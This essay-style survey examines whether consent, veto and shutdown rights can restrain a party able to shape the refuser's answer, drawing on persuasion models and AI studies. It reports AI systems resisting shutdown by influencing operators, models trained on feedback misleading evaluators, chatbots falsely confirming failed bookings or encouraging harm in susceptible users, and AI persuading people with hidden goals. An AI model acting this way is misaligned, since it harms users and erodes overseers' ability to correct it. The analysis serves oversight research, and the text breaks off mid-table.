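# Can a right to refuse restrain an agent that can change whether people refuse?

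## Rules that depend on someone's refusal

Many rules protect people by giving someone the power to say no. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without the patient's consent. On a committee that acts only by unanimity, one member's objection stops a proposal. The operators of an AI system can order it to shut down, and its developers try to build it so that it complies. Each of these is a refusal-dependent constraint, a rule that bars an act unless a certain person permits it, or as soon as that person objects.

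The refuser is the person whose consent, objection or shutdown order the rule relies on. The rule restrains someone else. In the troublesome cases, it restrains a powerful party, meaning a person, institution or AI system that can influence the refuser's answer. A surgeon decides what the patient hears about the alternatives. A chair decides when the committee votes and which papers it reads first. An AI system may write the report its operators use to decide whether to stop it.

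### Consent, veto and shutdown

Consent is an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. Cutting into someone's abdomen is ordinarily a grave wrong, but a surgeon may do it with the patient's informed agreement. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, says consent does the same for haircuts, contact sports and the use of personal data, by releasing other people from a standing duty to keep off. Philosophers dispute whether a willing state of mind is enough for consent. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, thinks the person must do something, knowing that it will count as consent. Telling a doctor with a needle to go ahead qualifies, and keeping quiet can too, when a chair asks a meeting for objections.

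That silent meeting is close to a case of veto, which is the power to stop an act by objecting to it. A consent requirement and a veto differ in what happens when the refuser does nothing. A patient who never answers the surgeon's question does not have the operation, except in an emergency, but a committee member who never opens the letter about a proposed sale loses the chance to block it. A powerful party that wants to get round a consent requirement therefore has to produce a yes, while one facing a veto only has to keep a no from arriving, often just by distracting or delaying the refuser.

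A shutdown instruction works like a standing veto, since operators can halt the system at any point but need not approve each step. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating those who correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. The paper's working example is a shutdown button, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) refers more generally to a shutdown request, however the operators make it. The ban on manipulation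 matters because a system that obeyed every shutdown request would still be out of its operators' control if it always ensured that nobody made one.

AI companies have written the idea into their public rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's account of the character it wants its Claude models to have, asks the model not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or stop it, and to influence its overseers only by legitimate means, though it may object strongly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI added a section on supporting oversight, correction and shutdown to its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its GPT models. Both documents are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that the models people actually use do not yet fully match its Model Spec (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt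 das Erinnern*, 2026).

### Why people adopt such rules

A refusal-dependent constraint settles what may happen without settling what would be good. Doctors may disagree about whether another round of chemotherapy is worth its side effects, and philosophers may disagree about what makes a life go well, but the hospital can ask the patient without waiting for either debate to end. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar point. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it would rather not do.

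Respect for autonomy provides a different ground for these rules, which would remain even if everyone agreed about the good. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* distinguishes a morality of humanity, which promotes others' welfare, from a morality of respect, which recognises people's authority to direct their own lives even imprudently, so that a foolish refusal still binds. Lillehammer's *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case* describes the capacity for self-government as a possible basis for limits on what others, including the state, may do to a competent adult.

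Healey distinguishes a person's control over what others do from her control over whether their doing it wrongs her, and argues that consent has value beyond both. He imagines Mary, who can raise a physical barrier whenever her husband Ted makes an unwanted sexual advance. Nothing happens to her against her will, and she keeps the moral power to decide whether his touching her would wrong her. Yet something is wrong with the marriage if she needs the barrier, because Ted does not treat her refusal as a reason to stop. For Healey, part of the value of consent, at least in close relationships, is that each person takes the other's answer into account when deciding what to do.

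The remaining attraction is practical, since the refuser may catch the powerful party's mistakes. Soares and colleagues expect that programmers will not specify a complex goal correctly at the first attempt. Askell and Carlsmith add that a model may have absorbed flawed values in training without being aware of it. They argue that deferring to human correction loses little if the model's values are good and averts the damage if they are bad. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) treats the shutdown button as a last resort, which should therefore work even when much else in the system is wrong, including the system's beliefs about what people want.

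A check for errors is useful to the extent that the checker's judgement does not inherit those errors. Many firms, for example, require a second signature on large payments. The second signatory catches the first one's mistake if she reads the invoice, but probably misses it if she reads only her colleague's summary.

### Kumar's question

In *Consent across power differentials*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Kumar (2024) asked how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a lot of control. He wrote that this is difficult mainly because the stronger party can manipulate any indicator of whether it is respecting those wishes, even without meaning to.

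Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different environments. The difference between environments can be as small as a change in the sitter's manner. The sitter wants the child to choose how the afternoon goes, but already knows that the child will ask to paint if the paints are set out and will ask for something else if they stay in the cupboard. Kumar wonders whether the child can still choose meaningfully.

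Kumar thinks the difficulty remains even when the stronger party is wholly committed to the other's autonomy, out of love or a strong moral sense, because goodwill does not make the child any less predictable. He expects it wherever people deal with children, animals, people with cognitive disabilities, oppressed groups or future generations. He thinks most people's intuitions about consent were shaped by cases where the stronger party has its own agenda, such as sexual assault, advertising, representative democracy and colonisation, so they see consent as a defence against selfishness and abuse. He also thinks a single round of information and agreement is an inadequate model. Much of respecting someone is leaving them room to change their mind and to notice later what they could not have foreseen, though a long relationship also gives the stronger party more chances to shape the answer.

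Kumar lists physical force, the backing of others, intelligence, speed, and knowledge the other side lacks as sources of power. One commenter said the list omits an obvious case, the boss who starts a relationship with an employee. The boss need not be cleverer than the employee or know more. He controls her career, so she risks more by turning him down. Another commenter pointed to powerful people surrounded by sycophants. A powerful person outranks her flatterers, but they still control what she hears, and if she announces that she hates flattery, they take care not to look like flatterers. The power that matters is therefore the power to influence whether someone refuses, and a subordinate may hold it over a superior. An AI system might have a good deal of this power even if its operators can switch it off in a second.

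Kumar tentatively suggests reducing the inequality itself and making decisions jointly, though he doubts that anyone can remove the inequality completely. A commenter proposed that a wiser and well-meaning party may steer the weaker one towards whatever the weaker one would accept if equally capable. Kumar replied that he was wary of the paternalism in such moral views.

### The argument

Writing out the steps of Kumar's question turns it into an argument against constraints that depend on refusal in general. "Conditions of refusal" means whatever the refuser's answer depends on: information, options, the consequences of saying no, competence, preferences, and a working way to give that answer.

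1. The rule bars an act only if the refuser's answer forbids it.
2. The refuser's answer depends on the conditions of refusal.
3. The powerful party can change those conditions by acts that the rule does not bar.
4. The powerful party has reason to change them.
5. So the rule does not reliably prevent what the refuser would otherwise have refused.

Premise 1 describes how the rule works. A consent requirement treats the lack of a yes as an answer that forbids the act, while a veto forbids it only if someone objects. Premise 2 is hard to dispute as a general claim, and theories of consent take it for granted. Hyams sorts the circumstances that many people think can spoil consent into poor alternatives, poor information and poor competence, and an answer depends on each of them.

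The argument depends more on premise 3. A bare rule that a surgeon may not operate without the patient's agreement covers the operation, but not the order in which the surgeon describes the treatments, the decision to hold the conversation late in the evening, or the failure to mention that physiotherapy sometimes works as well. For this reason, medical law in many countries supplements the rule with duties of disclosure. In a commercial example from Hyams, a company sells farmers a special strain of maize without telling them that it will ruin their soil within five years. The farmers agreed to pay, but he notes that it is disputed whether their agreement counts.

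For AI systems, Soares and colleagues give the standard defence of premise 4, the claim that the powerful party has reason to change the conditions. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to keep its programmers from pressing the shutdown button, and one way to do that is to influence the programmers' thinking. Designing an agent without such a reason is the core of the shutdown problem. The motive also makes premise 3 more likely to hold. Soares and colleagues observe that if designers penalise deception, an agent that still wants its programmers to believe something false has reason to look for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which proposes that AI systems follow strict duties, likewise expects a system with a duty not to interfere with its shutdown button to look for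 loopholes in that duty.

Thorstad objects that having goals does not show that an agent will seek to preserve itself. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and the fact that survival serves one of them does not show that it serves the whole set. This is a fair reply to the claim that nearly any AI system would resist shutdown. It is weaker against premise 4, because a reason to influence the refuser need not be selfish. The babysitter has an unselfish reason, the child's own good, and so does the surgeon who is convinced that the patient will die without the operation.

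Some influence requires no reason. The surgeon has to describe the treatments in some order, and the one described first may have an advantage. Without the motive in premise 4, though, such effects might push towards refusal as often as towards agreement.

The conclusion does not by itself show that anyone has been wronged. For example, a patient may be about to refuse surgery because he believes that one anaesthetic in ten is fatal, then agree to it after the surgeon corrects him. As step 5 says, the rule has failed to prevent something he would otherwise have refused, but nobody has wronged him. To show that someone has been wronged, a critic has to choose a baseline, the situation without the influence, and explain why the answer the person would have given there deserves more weight than the one he gave.

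In other cases the failure is serious and hard to detect from the rule's own records. Healey states the first sort of control, control over what others do, as a conditional: you will not do the thing unless I consent. That conditional remains true even if the other party can obtain consent whenever it likes. The records then show a signature on every form and no overridden objections, even though the refuser has lost the control that the rule was supposed to secure.

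Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several kinds of repair, and each denies one of the premises.

- Tests of valid consent deny premise 1, because under them the act stays forbidden despite a yes if the yes came from, say, coercion or fraud.
- Hypothetical consent, the consent a person would give under specified better conditions, denies premise 1 by making that answer decisive in place of the actual one.
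- Giving priority to a judgement that the refuser formed before the influence denies premise 2, since later changes in the conditions no longer affect the answer that counts.
- A prohibition on manipulation denies premise 3 by extending the rule to the acts that change the conditions.
- A requirement that the refuser stay able to judge when to say stop, which Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, develop for AI systems, denies premise 3 for influence that would destroy that ability.
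- Separation of roles denies premise 3 by taking control over the refuser's information and options away from the party that needs the permission.
- Utility indifference, a design that compensates an AI agent for being shut down so that it gains nothing by changing the chance of shutdown, denies premise 4.

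## How a refusal can be changed without being overruled

A patient can refuse an operation on Monday and agree to it on Thursday, with her right to refuse intact throughout, because something her answer depended on has changed. Kamenica (2019), surveying economists' work on persuasion, traces behaviour to preferences, information and technology, where technology means roughly what a person is able to do. Behaviour can therefore be influenced by changing any of the three. The conditions of refusal divide these more finely, and they also include who holds the veto, which an institution can change.

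### The conditions one by one

Sellers control much of the information their customers have. A car dealer decides how long the test drive lasts, and a software company decides which features to leave out of the free trial. The wording of information can also change a decision. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* discusses a patient whose doctor tells her either that 90% of patients survive the operation or that 10% die. She is more likely to agree if she hears the survival figure, though both figures state the same fact. Giving her both may not help, because their order can also affect her answer.

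Legislators often vote on proposals they cannot change. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) mentions treaties that a legislature may accept or reject but not modify, and bills that a committee brings to the floor under a rule against amendments. A legislator who would prefer a milder bill can vote against the one proposed, but has no milder one to vote for.

How much a person loses by refusing depends on what happens after they refuse. When a manufacturer stops making spare parts for its old printing presses, a customer who refuses to buy the new model may soon have no working press. Offering money for agreement has a similar effect, since anyone who refuses goes without the money. Threats of violence also make refusing worse, and they are a standard ground for treating consent as invalid.

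Competence differs from information, because a person may have all the facts and be unable to use them. A patient who could weigh the risks of surgery before a sedative may sign anything after it, even though she has the same information. Legislators who receive a nine-hundred-page bill an hour before the vote have a milder form of the same problem.

Preferences can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose a drinks company sponsors school canteens and the pupils acquire a taste for its products. Ten years later, they know exactly what the products contain and have plenty of alternatives, but they refuse the company's drinks less often because they now like them.

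Sometimes the powerful party leaves the refuser alone and seeks agreement from someone else instead. A developer who cannot win over a town council may persuade the national government to move planning decisions to a ministry. In the United States, two-thirds of each house of Congress can override the president's veto, so congressional leaders who have failed with the president can work on the legislators whose votes they still need.

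An agent can make a refusal harder to express. For example, a gym may let people join online but cancel only by registered letter, which keeps some members who have already decided to leave. This works only because the membership renews unless they cancel.

### The honest prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far information alone can take a powerful party when nobody lies and the refuser reasons perfectly. Their example has a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. The judge refuses the prosecutor what he wants by acquitting. At the outset both of them put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge thinks a wrongful conviction exactly as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model settles ties in the prosecutor's favour.)

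The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The judge knows what the prosecutor has chosen and why. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result, however it turns out.

Without any investigation the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that settles every case, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better by choosing a test that always incriminates the guilty and sometimes incriminates the innocent. Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom it incriminates. By Bayes's rule, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

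0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5. That requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3, so x can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor picks a test with exactly that false positive rate. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants, and the judge convicts all of them. The three investigations compare as follows for a hundred defendants.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
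|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| One that settles every case | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70 of the hundred defendants are innocent, and she convicts 60. This is rational, because each person she convicts is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so acquitting them would do no better. She gets 70 verdicts right by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have got the same number right by acquitting everyone without reading the file, whereas a full investigation would have given her 30 more correct verdicts.

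The prosecutor cannot push the figure above 60, because the judge follows Bayes's rule and her beliefs after the test must average out to what she believed at the start. Here that average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. To make her more suspicious of some defendants, he has to make her less suspicious of others. This loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted those others anyway. His best test therefore clears as few defendants as possible and leaves no suspicion of those it clears.

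Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in a model of selling. A car salesman may benefit from telling some customers that a car is wrong for them. The rest then trust him just enough to buy, and in the model the seller takes everything the customers could have gained from the purchase.

A stricter judge would get more information from the prosecutor. If she convicted only at 0.9, the same calculation would give him 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33 convictions in a hundred, with only about three wrongful. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a judge who could commit in advance to acquit whenever she was less than certain could force him to reveal everything. But she would have to keep that commitment, and a judge who wants to be right will be tempted to convict a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty. A little evidence of her own would also help her, since she is exactly indifferent between convicting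 and acquitting everyone the test incriminates.

### The agenda setter

The prosecutor changes what the judge knows but not her options. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal studied the opposite case, in which everyone is fully informed and one side controls the options. Their agenda setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and proposes one to the voters. The voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback set by law, such as zero or last year's level.

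Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 50, and he dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The fallback is 20, which is 30 below his ideal, so he will accept any budget from 20 to 80. In Cameron and McCarty's notation, a voter with an ideal point p and a fallback q below it accepts everything from q to 2p − q. The superintendent proposes 80 and gets it. If two officials had to compete for this voter's support, both would offer 50.

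If the fallback drops to 10, refusal would leave the voter 40 below his ideal, so he accepts anything up to 90. His preferences, his information and his right to vote no are unchanged. Romer and Rosenthal summarise the effect as "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat", and apply it to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The more decrepit the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve.

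Voters may even gain from giving up part of their right to refuse. If the law let the superintendent spend 40 without a vote, the fallback would be 40 and the voter would accept nothing above 60. He would end up 10 away from his ideal budget instead of 30. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that "zero-base" budgeting, under which a programme lapses unless legislators renew it, would restrain agencies whose work nobody wants stopped.

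Oregon provided something close to a test. Until 1987, many of its school districts had a fallback of zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept it at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change made districts much less able to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. This is one state over a few years, but it is evidence from real votes that what people lose by saying no affects how much they agree to.

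Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo (2002) that, when both sides know each other's preferences, the voter cannot get a better offer by continuing to refuse. Each refusal gives him another year at 20, after which he faces the same proposal. Cameron and McCarty also point out that nobody uses the veto under these conditions, because the proposer never offers anything the other side would reject. The veto still has an effect, because without it the superintendent would not have stopped at 80.

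Many powerful parties control both the proposal and the evidence. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, consider an interest group that drafts a bill and commissions the research on it. The status quo is 0 and the group wants 1. The policymaker does not know which policy would suit him best, and he accepts any positive proposal up to twice the level he expects to suit him best. Suppose his best policy is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. His expectation is then 0, so he vetoes every positive proposal and the group gains nothing from writing the bill.

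The group can change this with a study that reveals only whether his best policy lies above −1/3. With probability 2/3 it does. Learning this raises his expectation to 1/3, and he accepts a bill at 2/3. If the group's losses grow with the square of the distance from its goal, no other study would serve it better. The policymaker is again indifferent between that bill and the status quo.

### What a rational veto guarantees

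In all three examples the refuser ends up exactly as well off as if she had always refused. The judge gets 70 verdicts right, the voter gets a budget 30 away from his ideal, and the policymaker does no better than under the status quo. The powerful party cannot push them any lower, because a refuser can always ignore what she hears and say no, which gives her the fallback. If she says yes only when she expects to do at least as well as the fallback, and her expectations are correct on average, then on average she does at least that well. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion are probably not fully rational.

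So a right to refuse is worth something even against an opponent who controls all the evidence or writes every proposal. But it does not entitle the refuser to any of the gains from agreement, and in these models the powerful party takes all of them. It also protects only the refuser. The judge's score is the same whether she follows the prosecutor's test or acquits everyone, but following the test sends 30 innocent people to prison.

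The powerful party can take the whole gain only if it knows exactly how far it can go before the other party refuses. In Robertson's model, the judge is averse to losses, and a prosecutor who underestimates that aversion cannot persuade her at all. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023), the proposer does not know the veto player's ideal point and can make one offer after another. If both sides are patient, this uncertainty can eliminate most of the proposer's advantage, although under some conditions there are other outcomes in which he does as well as if he could commit to his future offers. A refuser therefore has reason to keep her preferences private.

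Repeated dealings make that harder. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies people who move only part of the way from their old belief to the one the evidence supports. If the judge moves 70% of the way, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring a perfect reasoner's belief in guilt to about 0.59 before she will convict. As long as he has only one test to present, her stubbornness helps her. He gets 51 convictions in a hundred instead of 60, and she gets 79 verdicts right instead of 70.

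The prosecutor may not know at first how stubborn the judge is, but Pan and colleagues show that he can find out with little loss. He begins with stronger evidence than he needs and weakens it in small steps until she refuses. He starts on the strong side because evidence that is slightly too strong loses him only a few convictions, while evidence that is slightly too weak loses him all of them. His total loss from not knowing how stubborn she is grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of cases, which is about 1.9 for a thousand cases and only 2.6 for a million. The result assumes that she answers each case on its merits. A judge who realised what he was doing could slow him down by occasionally refusing when she would rather agree.

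### When the guarantee fails

The right to refuse guarantees only that a person does no worse than the fallback, so an agent that can worsen the fallback can weaken the guarantee. Kamenica and Gentzkow forbid the prosecutor to affect the judge's payoffs, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law prevents the superintendent from changing the fallback. But a highway department that also maintains the old bridge can let that bridge decay. If the voter's fallback drops from 20 to 10, he is guaranteed only a budget within 40 of his ideal, instead of within 30. In the extreme case of a robber with a knife, the victim does no worse by handing over her wallet than by refusing, but only because the robber has made refusal so dangerous.

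The refuser also needs to understand her evidence correctly. Suppose the prosecutor's test incriminated everybody and the judge believed it was never wrong. She would convict all hundred defendants and be right about 30 of them, compared with 70 if she had never heard of the test. A prosecutor could cause this by lying, but he may not need to. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) cites work by Levy and colleagues (2022) on people who overlook the connections between their sources. A judge makes this mistake if she hears from five experts who all read the same laboratory report and counts five separate findings. Someone who sends her several messages can make her believe whatever he likes, regardless of the truth. According to *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), people who overlook connections between the facts themselves can also end up worse off.

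Even the stubborn judge loses some of her advantage if the prosecutor may keep ordering tests. Azrieli and Das study people who update too little and never rule anything out completely. Such a judge still thinks a defendant may be guilty after a test has cleared him, so the prosecutor can order more tests and sometimes obtain a conviction. If only innocent people pass the original test, every conviction the prosecutor wins this way is wrongful. Azrieli and Das show that his power over her stays limited however long he continues, but the same cannot be said of his power over a judge who counts one report five times.

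Both examples have a single refuser whose no is final. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows, with three voters, that majority voting removes that protection. Suppose a new road will benefit one of three districts, but nobody knows which. The winning district gains 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. Every district therefore expects to lose 0.3 on average, and all three vote against the road.

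The politician who wants the road then commissions a survey that names one district the road will not benefit, chosen at random from the two losers. The other two districts now each have an even chance of being the winner and expect to gain 0.05, so they vote for the road and outvote the named district. This happens whichever district the survey names, so the politician always gets her road, even though each district still expects to lose 0.3 before the survey. All the voters were rational, well informed and free to vote no. If the vote had required unanimity, the named district would have blocked the road every time.

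A setter who can hold several votes in a row may do better still. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a setter whose proposals are each voted on against whatever the previous vote left in place. If preferences meet a condition that holds in many settings, including the division of a budget, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters foresee what she is doing.

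A lost or blocked refusal defeats the guarantee under a veto, but not under a consent requirement, because silence then leaves the refuser with the fallback. If the budget passed unless the voter with an ideal of 50 objected, he could get a budget of 100 because his objection had not yet arrived.

The guarantee depends on the refuser comparing each offer with the fallback, so reduced competence destroys it more directly. A judge so exhausted that she grants whatever the prosecutor requests will convict all hundred defendants, and 30 of those convictions will be correct. Having the power to acquit and a file containing everything she needs to know does not help her.

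Changed preferences cause a different kind of trouble. The guarantee is that the refuser will not do worse by her own standards, which assumes that she has only one set of them. Suppose the superintendent, before announcing the budget, runs a campaign that moves the voter's ideal from 50 to 70. The fallback is still 20, and the superintendent proposes 100. The voter gladly accepts, because 100 is 30 away from his new ideal and the fallback is 50 away, so accepting leaves him 20 better off than refusing. Measured against his old ideal, however, the budget is 50 too high and the fallback only 30 too low, so accepting leaves him 20 worse off.

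## Evidence that AI systems can sway the people who judge them

In the models, the prosecutor knows exactly how the judge will respond, and the superintendent knows exactly how the voter will. An AI system that reports to its operators or answers a patient's questions faces real people, who may be easier or harder to sway than the models assume. Experiments are therefore needed to show how far premise 3 holds for AI systems, that is, how far they can change the conditions of refusal.

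Three claims that are easily confused have different levels of support. There is strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions. The evidence that training a system on people's approval can reward it for misleading them is good in some settings and disputed in others. There seems to be no direct test of whether an AI system could reliably turn a determined refusal into permission.

### Two early demonstrations

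AI companies train their chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF training makes people worse at judging a model's output. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. They hired 35 evaluators to judge the answers and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage and two possible answers in front of them. The students had ten minutes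 for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after the RLHF training.

The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed how often the models were right. In one of the two question-answering set-ups, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing, and the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The students' error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

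Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages too short to settle about 87% of the questions, and that the model supplying the ratings had not seen the passages at all. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its ratings only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

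People with the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after a model was trained to be convincing, and that finding survives the critique. The critique undermines the further claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models. Ordinary RLHF may still produce them on tasks where the model cannot find the right answer and the rater cannot check it, but the experiment does not show how common those tasks are.

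In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on a different signal, the thumbs-up that a user gives after a conversation, with other language models playing the users. (Carroll is also one of the three critics of Wen and colleagues.) In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error. With training, it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, a chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who rewarded it for doing so.

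Few real users would reward that, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy clients susceptible. The chatbot learned to identify them from hints in their background and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the untrained model. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful replies as for the user's own good.

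The remedies the researchers tried worked only in some cases. Filling up to three-quarters of the training data with safety examples made little difference to the therapist chatbot. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations and began discouraging people from booking instead. The users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into them. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can learn to do with such people if they exist, but not how many there are.

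### What real users and evaluators reward

Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy, suggest that people do rate sycophantic answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, both when reading about hypothetical situations and when chatting with a model themselves. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier work in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

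Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users choose when to rate, and the correlation does not prove that the distortion pleased them. A test on a preference model, the kind of model that supplies the ratings in RLHF, is more telling. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes scored the riskier of two replies higher.

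Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), automated judges often work from written criteria such as supportiveness or courtesy, and training can amplify agreement with the user if the criteria describe these qualities as validating people and avoiding conflict.

Together, these studies give good reason to think that training on approval can reward misleading the judge. The case is strongest when the judge is a user, because a user's rating comes with a whole conversation about that user, whereas the model usually has little information about a paid annotator. Williams and colleagues make this point, and Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for user feedback has already created incentives to mislead in commercial systems. It is still unclear how strongly ordinary training on paid annotators' ratings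 has the same effect.

### Changing opinions in conversation

The evidence that AI can change opinions now extends beyond small models and simulated people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

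The human persuaders could win cash prizes. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows each group's effect in points of agreement, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
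| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Their lead came from how much text they produced. They replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words at a time, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

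The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The guarantee that a refuser does no worse than the fallback may therefore not hold for people who cannot tell true claims from false ones in a fast conversation.

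When a rule depends on a yes or a no, the number of people who change sides matters more than the average shift. Of those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The figure includes mild opponents as well as strong ones, so a participant who went from 45 to 55 counts the same as one who went from 5 to 95.

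When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but less so about permissions, which take effect when people give them. A patient who agrees to an operation on Thursday may return to her old view by the following spring, but by then she has had the operation. The follow-up also came too late to show how much of the effect survives the first few days, which matters for a patient who has a week to reconsider.

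The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

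Google DeepMind's researchers used a tougher comparison in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half. The table shows what percentage of the people who started on the other side ended up on the favoured one, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

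| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
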